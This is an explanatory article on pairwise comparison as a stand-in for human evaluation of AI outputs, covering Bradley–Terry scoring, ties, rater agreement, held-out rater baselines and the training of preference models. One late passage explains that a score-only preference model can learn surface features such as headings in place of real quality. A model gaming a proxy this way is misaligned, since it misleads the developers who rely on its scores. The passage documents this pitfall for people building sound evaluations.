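# Pairwise comparison by people and models as a substitute for scarce human evaluation

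## What a pairwise comparison measures and what it stands in for

In a pairwise comparison, a judge, either a person or a language model, sees two items and chooses the better one. In AI work, the items are usually two outputs for the same prompt, such as two answers to one question. Some versions let the judge declare a tie. Developers use the choices to rank AI systems, select among candidate answers and train new models.

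The method is popular because expert judgement is scarce. AI systems write far more than experts can read, so nobody checks most outputs. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites HealthBench, a test of health advice for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria. *K-Bench* itself, which is built from scientists' requests to an AI agent, used no human scorers. Three language models made 4,806 assessments for $997, about 21 cents each. A cheaper judgement of this kind is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the human evaluation one actually wants.

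### The chain of substitutions

Pairwise comparison usually relies on a chain of proxies. Suppose a company wants its assistant to give personal advice that helps people over the following months. It cannot wait that long to find out, so the nearest substitute is the opinion of a careful expert who reads the reply. Experts are expensive, so the company hires raters to choose between two replies. Raters disagree, so it asks several about each pair and keeps the option most of them chose, called the majority label.

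Buying majority labels for every new pair still costs too much. The company can instead train a preference model, which learns from human choices to score outputs or to predict the preferred one. A preference model is usually called a reward model when its score trains another system. The company can also skip that training and use a prompted judge, which is a general language model asked in a prompt which of the two replies is better.

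Error can enter at every link. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at the first link, people value advice for what it does over time, but developers collect feedback when people read the reply. Readers can prefer replies that agree with them. In one of the study's experiments, 159 raters ranked replies twice, by what the advice seeker would want now and by what would help in the longer run. A retrained model beat the baseline on the longer-run ranking and roughly tied with it on the other. The longer-run ranking was still a prediction by strangers, because nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice.

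Replacing experts with hired raters can lose a lot of information. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reanalysed the scores that three experts and five crowd workers gave to article summaries by 16 systems. It measured how much raters differ over which systems are good, relative to how much the systems themselves differ. This was 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, and the five crowd workers' combined scores carried almost no information about which system was better. The result for language models was 0.07 to 0.13, so they were more consistent than the experts, though not necessarily more correct.

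A majority label also discards the margin of the vote, so five votes to none and three votes to two produce the same label. The last step, replacing people with a model, adds further disagreement. The two model judges that Kumar and colleagues tested matched the majority of human rankings on 72–73% of pairs.

Errors accumulate when one judge stands in for another. Suppose an expert picks the better reply 90% of the time, a rater matches the expert 80% of the time, and a model matches the rater 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model picks the better reply about 64% of the time. Shared errors are harder to notice. If raters and the model both favour long replies, they will agree more often, but that agreement is not evidence that the replies they pick are better.

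### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which uses comparisons to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. In his account, each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer two items are on the scale, the more often the lower one wins, so the share of times each wins gives the distance between them. The method depends on this variation, because a judge whose impressions never varied would reveal only the order of the items.

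Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the idea its most common form in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model in the 1920s. Each item has a positive strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The odds that A wins are simply *a* to *b*. Taking logarithms turns strengths into scores, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

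so the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one item wins. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units. In practice the calculation runs backwards: a computer starts from the recorded choices and finds the scores that make those choices most probable.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds of A over B are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds of B over C are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the model, the odds of A over C are the product, 3.5, so A should beat C 3.5 / 4.5 = 78% of the time. We can estimate this without comparing A with C directly. The choice of curve hardly matters here, since Thurstone's version, with bell-shaped variation, also gives 78%.

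### What the model assumes

The prediction for A and C holds only if all three items lie on one scale, so that *better* means the same thing in every comparison and for every judge. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of preference learning, lists two ways this can fail. Different attributes can decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide between A and B, while tone decides between B and C. Raters can also want different things, and then pairwise choices alone are not enough to work out the mix of preferences among the raters.

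Either failure can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the items A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

Results can also violate a single scale without forming a cycle, which is easier to miss. In Thurstone's model, Bradley and Terry's, and any other that adds the same kind of random noise to fixed scores, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. In the example that is 70%, so the single scale would be wrong if A beat C only 60% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on language models' own preferences, including choices in moral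 dilemmas, and found violations beyond what noise would produce for every model and dataset. Those preferences were over outcomes, and may be messier than judgements of whether a summary is coherent.

For summaries, the damage looks modest. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Across the study's four criteria, 33–67% of articles had at least one cycle. These percentages overstate the problem, because eight summaries make 56 triples and a single cycle is enough for an article to count. The judging did fail on the worst article, where 30% of triples formed cycles. Rearranging the rankings to remove cycles did not reliably bring them closer to human rankings, so a cycle is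 more useful as a warning about a particular article than as something to repair.

The model also assumes that position does not matter, because its formula contains only the two strengths. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the same judge saw it first rather than second. For two evenly matched systems, that would turn a 50–50 split into roughly 54–46 in favour of the one shown first.

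### Ties

The basic formula has no room for ties, and they are common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) counted them in 20.4% of about 1.37 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. One shortcut is to record each tie as half a win and half a loss. Roger Davidson's extension of 1970 gives ties a probability of their own:

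P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The number ν (nu) sets how common ties are, and when it is zero, the formula reduces to the original. With ν at 0.5, the pair that split 70–30 gives A 57%, B 24% and a tie 19%. The ratio of A's wins to B's is still 7 to 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted to preserve that ratio. An earlier model, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, does not preserve it. They based their model on the idea that a judge may not notice a small difference.

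Both models make ties most likely between items of equal strength. It is less clear whether ties indicate equal strength in practice. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% were ties. Closeness in the ratings of the two AI models being compared barely predicted a tie. The type of question was a better predictor, with ties 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made them slightly better at predicting later votes, including ties.

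*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Among Chatbot Arena pairings with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate fell as the gap between the two models grew, with a correlation of −0.575. The two results are probably compatible, because this one uses hundreds of votes for each pairing, which averages out differences between questions, while Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the question matters most. A single tie is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good, since the question may just have been too easy to separate them.

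### Pairs or separate scores

Evaluators can either pick the better of two outputs or score each one. The usual view, repeated in *Who can we trust?* (2026), is that comparisons are more stable and closer to human judgement. They are also supposed to be easier for people, who need not decide what a 7 means. But comparing takes more judgements, since eight outputs need eight scores but make 28 possible pairs. For one task, testing whether a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups equally, *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) needed twice as many pairs as single labels for the same statistical power.

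For model judges, the most detailed evidence on consistency comes from Anand. In the scoring part of the study, nine judges rated answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, using four sets of questions. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in systems' results that comes from the systems themselves. With one judge and unlimited questions, it can rise no higher than

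S / (S + J)

where S is the variance between systems and J is the variance that arises because particular judges favour particular systems. The number of questions does not appear, so asking more of them cannot lift the ceiling. It lay between 0.600 and 0.792 with all nine judges, and between 0.798 and 0.929 with the six current ones.

In the pairwise part, four judges compared 12 systems with one fixed baseline on 24 questions, in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, and one judge was enough. However, only 11 systems had complete data, and the uncertainty interval runs from 0.934 to 1. Without the oldest systems, which are easy to tell apart, the estimates were 0.954 and 0.974, with an interval reaching down to 0.824. That interval overlaps with what current judges achieve by scoring on the better question sets. Better instructions also closed part of the gap between scoring and comparison.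 When the judges used MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers, the ceiling for that question set rose from 0.623 to 0.798. Comparison therefore has a clear advantage over a vague scoring scale and a smaller one over a good scale.

Small differences can go undetected even when the ceiling is high. With one judge and 500 questions, Anand's pairwise design could detect only gaps in win rate of about 10 percentage points or more. Reliability measures how consistent an evaluation's results are with each other, and it can improve much more than agreement with experts does. On the article summaries, more judges and more items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

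*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) checked both formats against reference labels on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. Scoring each answer separately left 59.8% of pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when the prompt asked for a choice. Excluding ties, agreement with the reference rose from 75.2% with separate scores to 81.1% with choices. The real gain is larger, because the 75.2% covers only the minority of pairs whose scores differed. When every tie is counted as half right, agreement rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

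Some of that decisiveness may not reflect a real difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, differences too small to distinguish from chance. When asked to choose, the same models still picked winners, but on many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed between runs. Landesberg's result shows that forced choices are not mostly noise, at least for a stronger judge. But a single verdict on a close pair is weak evidence, and repeating the question is an easy way to identify such pairs.

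The advantage also depends on what the judge has to assess. Kumar and colleagues studied how closely a reply matched a human adviser's approach, in how comforting or challenging it was and how far it respected the person's judgement and the facts. Two model judges assessed six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. When each judge scored replies separately, the two agreed on which of two candidates was closer to the human reply 74.6% of the time. When each judge compared the two candidates directly with the human reply, in both orders, they agreed 87.7% of the time. Kumar and colleagues estimate that reaching a correlation of .8 would take about seven judge calls per candidate with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

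The difference grew after the researchers filtered the pairs for use in training. The second judge agreed with the preference in 87–90% of pairs built from comparisons, but in only 47–53% of pairs built from separate scores, which is no better than guessing.

Judges who scored replies one at a time agreed more about the quality of the advice than about approach. Their quality scores correlated at .59 among replies from one model and .78 between models, compared with .36 for approach. The study gives no matching figure for pairwise comparisons of quality, so it does not show that separate scores are more reliable than comparisons for judging quality. It does suggest that a judge with a usable scale, here five named criteria such as truthfulness and potential harm, has less to gain from seeing a second output. Anand's result with MT-Bench's own instructions also suggests this.

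### Order without level

The evidence favours pairwise comparison for ranking systems or picking one answer from several. But pairwise comparisons cannot show whether an answer is good enough, because two excellent answers can produce exactly the same data as two useless ones. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged.

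K-Bench shows that judges can agree on how models rank but disagree on how good their work is. Brueckner and colleagues gave 178 requests from users of a scientific AI service to nine models, and three model judges scored each of the 1,602 results from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. The judges ranked the nine models almost identically, with agreement of .955 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but their average scores were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. Two of the nine models reached the acceptable level on average according to two judges, but none did according to the third. Since no scientist scored any of the work, the study can't show which judges were right.

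The paper also turns the scores into pairs, counting the higher of two scores from the same judge on the same task as a win. The judges were not asked which of two results was better. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 in 64% of the pairs that had a winner. Even this part of the order is uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges and the other two put Claude first. On 22 of the 178 tasks, no model produced work that most of the judges thought would satisfy the scientist without follow-up. A comparison on one of those tasks can still have a winner, but the win rate doesn't show that the winning work fell short of that standard.

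Order is easier to reproduce for a statistical reason. When one judge assesses two systems on the same tasks, the judge's general strictness and the difficulty of the tasks affect both systems and cancel in the difference. Anand notes that they do not cancel when a system is measured against a fixed standard, so all of that variation counts as error. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests models as graders of students' mathematics, uses separate scores because a teacher has to decide how many marks each solution earns regardless of what other students wrote.

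An evaluator who needs an absolute measure of quality can still use comparisons if one side of each pair is of known quality, such as work that experts have already accepted. A win then indicates absolute quality, but only as far as the judge can recognise what made the accepted work acceptable. Alternatively, experts can write down what counts as good enough for each task, as the HealthBench physicians did. K-Bench could not do this because it drew its requests at random from live traffic and needed a single rubric written before the tasks were known.

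## Collecting human choices and measuring how well people agree

Developers need pairs labelled by people to train preference models and to check prompted judges. Before collecting these labels, they have to decide who the raters will be, what instructions the raters will follow, whether they may call a tie, and how many of them will see each pair.

### Raters and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare short summaries of Reddit posts, and released more than 64,000 of the comparisons. In an earlier project, hired labelers and researchers meant different things by quality. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, but the researchers thought the results were fairly poor.

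To avoid the same problem, the team first made many comparisons itself and discussed disagreements with a few labelers. It then wrote instructions for a larger group, recruited through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies. New labelers went through paid training, and the team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could see which labelers disagreed with each other. It dismissed the weakest performers.

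The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one off against another. Labelers also had to write down their interpretation of each summary before reading the post, because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

This training teaches labelers to judge more as the researchers do. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this, because they defined a good summary as one that they themselves would judge good. But high agreement between labelers and researchers then comes partly from how the labelers were selected, and it is weak evidence of what Reddit users would prefer.

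Other teams have hired specialists. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 203 professional travel planners to compare itineraries for destinations they knew. Software first removed itineraries that broke basic rules, such as visiting a museum outside its opening hours, so the planners could concentrate on quality. Trained generalists can be much cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of preference models, used fewer than 20 annotators. Each pair took them between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

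Experts can disagree often. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. With only two votes, a disagreement has no majority, so the "expert label" on about half the pairs depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Many datasets can't be checked this way. The study tried to use PRISM, but no two people in that dataset rated the same item. Another dataset, HelpSteer2, contains only averaged scores.

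### Ties and degrees of preference

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a typical set-up. The rater scores each answer from 1 to 5, can mark common failures, and then chooses among five options: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better. Software shuffles the order of the answers. To calculate a win rate, Cohere ignores the strength of the preference and counts each tie as half a win. Using the full preference scale did not change how models ranked, but it helped raters feel confident in their choices.

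The travel planners' third option was to say that neither itinerary was good enough, which is more informative than a tie because it records that both failed.

Analysts measuring agreement must also decide how to handle ties. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, and Qu and colleagues dropped pairs with no majority. Both choices remove some of the hardest pairs, so people look more consistent than they would on the full set.

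### What 72% agreement implies

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. To turn that into an estimate of accuracy, suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each labeler finds it with the same probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.72

which gives r = 0.83. (The equation has a second solution, 0.17, which describes labelers who are usually wrong in the same way. Agreement alone can't rule that out.) A majority of three is right when at least two of the three are:

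r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 0.92

A researcher who is as accurate as the labelers should then match the majority 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of the time, because they match when both are right or both are wrong. On the pairs with enough labels to test this, taking the most common label of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

If the model is roughly right, even a perfect judge would match a single labeler only 83% of the time. A judge that scores 80% against single labels could therefore be very good. By the same calculation, going from one rater to three raises accuracy from 83% to 92%, while going from three to five adds only four more points.

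Labelers' errors may not be independent, because some pairs are hard for everyone. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeler and the pair. In an extreme case, 44% of pairs would be obvious and people would choose at random on the rest. Labelers would again agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote of three would match a researcher no more often than a single labeler does. The observed gain of five points is close to the six that independent errors would produce, so voting does seem to cancel real mistakes. However, most of the agreement rates in the study have margins of error of two to four points, so a fair number of choices could still be random.

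Shared errors are worse, because voting reinforces them. The labelers had the same training and discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room, so they may well have shared some errors, which the calculation would count as correct answers. Discussion also makes agreement harder to interpret. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, compared with 65–80% otherwise. Some of that increase must come from catching careless mistakes, but some may come from people giving in to others.

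Qu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to three options. Two experts who are both wrong now agree only half the time, because there are two wrong answers, so the equation becomes

r² + (1 − r)² / 2 = 0.7169

and r is 0.84. As a check, they use the model to predict how often all three experts agree. The prediction is about 59%, and so is the observed figure. This is a weak test, though. If no pair ever drew three different answers, pairwise agreement of 71.69% would force unanimity on 57.5% of pairs, whether the disagreements came from random slips or from pairs that were toss-ups.

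Their automatic evaluator agreed with the expert labels on 60.29% of pairs. They then use *r* to correct this score for errors in the labels, and estimate the evaluator's true accuracy at 68.9%. But the correction assumes that each label comes from a single expert, who is right 84% of the time, whereas the 60.29% was measured against majority labels. Under the same model, a majority label is right about 96% of the time when a majority exists. Redoing the correction with that figure gives about 62%, barely above the raw score.

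### More pairs or more raters

Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels to find out which of two systems people prefer, and the better system truly wins 55% of the time. The team could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Wrong labels pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If labelers are right 83% of the time, the measured win rate would be about 53.3% with single labels and 54.2% with the majority vote of three. But the larger sample is more precise, so its result lies 3.6 standard errors above 50%, compared with 2.7 for the smaller one. The team should therefore label more pairs once each.

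*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion labels instead of comparisons. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first extra label. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label per pair.

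Checking a judge still requires repeated labels, because only they show how often people agree with each other. A team can buy one label each for most pairs and several each for a smaller set, much as OpenAI did with its shared pool.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

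Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. The travel planners had almost the same raw agreement but a kappa of 0.54, because people agree by chance less often when there are three options. Lopsided choices raise chance agreement. If two raters each pick the left-hand answer 90% of the time without reading, they will agree on 82% of pairs and have a kappa of zero.

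Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and a version by Joseph Fleiss handles more. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is more flexible than kappa because it works when some raters skip items, and on an ordered scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For two options chosen equally often, alpha and kappa are nearly the same.

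A simple check on whether labels carry any signal is to compare them with random ones. Five raters who choose at random will be unanimous on 6% of pairs, split four to one on 31% and split three to two on 63%. Labels with similar shares are probably worthless. Where people have compared three outputs in all three pairings, a rate of cycles well below the random 25% is another good sign. Labels that pass show that raters are responding to something in the outputs, though it may not be quality.

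### The held-out rater baseline

If a model judge matches the majority label on 75% of pairs, whether that is good depends on how often a person would match it. The held-out rater baseline is the rate at which one human rater matches the majority of the *other* raters. The rater's own vote is excluded because counting it would give them credit for agreeing with themselves. With five raters, the average match rate depends on how the votes split.

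| Split | Own vote counted | Own vote left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When five raters split 3–2, each majority rater is compared with a 2–2 tie among the other four, which counts as half a match. Each minority rater is compared with a 3–1 majority for the other option, which counts as no match. The average over the five raters is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.3.

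Including a rater's own vote in the majority can inflate that rater's measured agreement a lot. If five raters chose by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time, and with three raters the figure would be 75%. Leaving out each rater's own vote brings both figures down to 50%, the correct rate for random choices.

The opposite mistake is to compare a model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people. This favours the model because a majority is a steadier target than one person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the model judge matched the human majority on the persuasiveness of arguments 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. If errors are independent and people are equally accurate, 56% agreement implies that each person is right 67% of the time. Such a person would match the majority of three others about 59% of the time, and no more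 than 67% of the time however many others there were. The fair gap is therefore smaller than 16 points, but the model still matches the majority more often than a person would. A direct check that left out one person at a time supports this. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the omitted person did.

### Why judges seem to beat people on contested items

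The table also shows that the held-out human scores 0.3 on 3–2 splits, below the 0.5 that a coin toss would score. The coin toss scores higher only because the analyst selected pairs on which these particular people disagreed. That selection guarantees those people a low score but has no effect on the coin toss.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much this matters by reanalysing three software engineering studies in which people had rated items on five-point scales. Three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of code, six rated each of 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes), and nine students rated each of 124 code snippets for readability. For each study, He and colleagues took the model judge that the original researchers had found best and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure its agreement with the median human rating.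 They compared this with the agreement among the raters and with a held-out baseline, which measures each rater's agreement with the median of the others.

| Task and criterion | Among raters | Held-out rater | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
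| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The models seem to beat people at explaining why a change was made and at readability when judged by the agreement among raters. But they fall short of the held-out baseline in all nine rows, though the gap is small for "why" and not statistically significant for readability.

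He and colleagues then looked at contested commit messages, where ratings of "why" differed by two points or more. On these, GPT-4 reached 0.63, while agreement among raters was only 0.40. A held-out rater reached 0.57, which was not significantly lower than GPT-4. To deal with the selection effect, they also split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group to pick the contested messages and the other to measure agreement. GPT-4's lead over the median rating shrank to 0.03, but it kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 over individual raters.

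The code summaries had too few raters to split, so He and colleagues held out one rater to act as the judge and used disagreement between the other two to pick the contested summaries. On content, the held-out rater beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested on the same summaries and against the same two people, beat it by 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater therefore looks superhuman under this test, by a wider margin than the model does.

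Newer judges gave broadly similar results. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine the verdicts of several model judges. None beat the original judge in more than four of the nine rows. The main exception was readability, where the two combined systems scored 0.52 and 0.46, against a human baseline of 0.40. Neither lead was significant in the main analysis, but one was significant in a follow-up check.

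For cases that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It measures how far a judge's ratings are from individual human ratings, on a scale where random scoring gets 0 and a typical human gets 1. It weights each item by how much closer people's ratings are to each other than to random scores, so an item rated 5, 5 and 5 counts heavily and one rated 1, 3 and 5 drops out. On commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for "what" and 0.87 for "why". On readability, most judges scored between 0.6 and 1.1 with widely overlapping margins of error, because the students agreed so little that the human and random reference points were close together.

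All of this concerns ratings, where a judge can agree less with people just because it is stricter than they are. Strictness cancels out in a pairwise comparison, so the size of the shortfall may be different for pairs. The selection effect still applies to pairs, as the 3–2 example shows.

### The alternative annotator test

A held-out baseline shows how a judge compares with people, but not how close the judge needs to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal rule for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test runs as follows.

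1. Set one rater aside. On each item, work out what share of the remaining raters the model agrees with, and what share the absent rater agrees with.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. An item on which they do equally well counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, ε (epsilon).
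4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The share of raters the model beats is its winning rate, ω (omega), and it passes if ω is at least 0.5.

The allowance exists because models are cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Passing therefore means that a model is not much worse than a person, and the test is most lenient for comparisons with experts, whose judgements cost the most.

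Even so, all six models in the main results failed on MT-Bench, the one dataset of pairwise comparisons between chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, but every model's winning rate was zero. Part of the reason may be that each item had about two expert labels on average, so setting one expert aside usually left only one remaining rater. A failure under these conditions shows that the evidence was insufficient, not that the models were worse than experts. The models also date from 2024.

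In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to grading German law exams, again with scores instead of pairs. Three blind human reviewers of the same answer were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of six model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on answers written by people, each beating three of the five reviewers. On answers written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell from 0.60 to zero.

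That drop matters because most judges have to assess model-written answers. However, each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 answers, and the uncertainty interval around the 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Only 15 of the 45 answers came from models, so a winning rate of zero could easily reflect a lack of data. The judge's correlation with the average human grade also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, which suggests that at least some of the decline is real.

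The test examines each rater separately, so it suits small panels whose members label many items. Preference data often come from large pools in which each person labels only a few. For such pools, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels per item at random, replace one with the model's, and see whether Krippendorff's alpha falls, repeating this on many resampled versions of the data. The model passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by clearly less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. They checked their test on one dataset of image labels with known right answers. Eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

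When people barely agree, the newer test can pass a judge that chooses at random. If a random judge replaces one of three people, only one of the three pairs of labels can agree better than chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If alpha starts at 0.28, as it does on MultiPref, it falls by far more than the allowed 0.07. But if it starts at 0.04, it falls by less than 0.03 when the test allows nearly 0.1, so the random judge can pass. In simulations, random judges began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 60% when there are two options and people choose each equally often.

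Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall short of that. Alpha was 0.12 for two sets of image comparisons, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for synthetic speech. For data like these, they advise getting labels that people agree on before asking whether a model could supply them.

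## Training a preference model on human choices

A preference model trained on human choices can score a new response by running a language model over it once, but getting reliable scores from a limited number of human choices is difficult.

### From language model to score

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next word. To build a preference model, a developer replaces this layer with a much smaller one, called the head, which outputs a single number. *CRISP* (2026), which trains models to judge cultural propriety, gives the usual formula:

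score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the hidden state at the end of the response, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The head's weights start out random. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Score the response that the rater chose.
2. Score the response that the rater rejected, using the same model and prompt.
3. Subtract the second score from the first to get the margin, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the margin into a predicted probability, σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).
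4. Calculate the loss, −log σ(margin), and adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce it.

| Margin | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each correction is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the human's choice. A margin of 1 in the wrong direction produces a correction of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the same margin in the right direction. Corrections shrink as that probability rises but never reach zero, so a model trained repeatedly on the same pairs will keep widening their margins.

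Like other Bradley–Terry scores, these have no natural zero, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, and each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. If an answer about tax scores 4 and one about cooking scores 2, nothing in the training data shows that the tax answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero. This gives the scale an overall reference point, but not one for each post.

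### The 2020 recipe and its successors

Stiennon and colleagues used this method on their Reddit comparisons to train preference models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They started each one from a language model that they had already trained to summarize Reddit posts. They trained each preference model on every comparison once, in batches of 64, so a full pass over the 64,832 comparisons they released takes about 1,000 updates.

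The results depended on the head's random starting weights and on the order of the data, so the team trained three to ten versions and kept the one that did best on a development set. To choose it, the team used only labels the labelers were highly confident in, which it expected to match its own judgement about 80% of the time.

The basic method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a 72-billion-parameter model with a linear head, trained on human preference pairs in batches of 256. It also tested longer training and found that a single pass over the data worked best.

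Some preference models now write out their reasoning before choosing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains why. A human choice doesn't show which qualities decided it, so a model that only outputs a score may learn surface features that happen to accompany good answers. If accurate answers in the training data tend to have headings, the model can lower its loss by rewarding headings. A model that reasons first can check the facts or the arithmetic before choosing, but this takes more compute because it writes text for each judgement.

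Developers typically train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a verdict that matches the human choice. But with only two options, a verdict based on worthless reasoning still matches by chance half the time and is rewarded. One remedy is to train the model on human-written critiques, so that it also learns from people's reasons.

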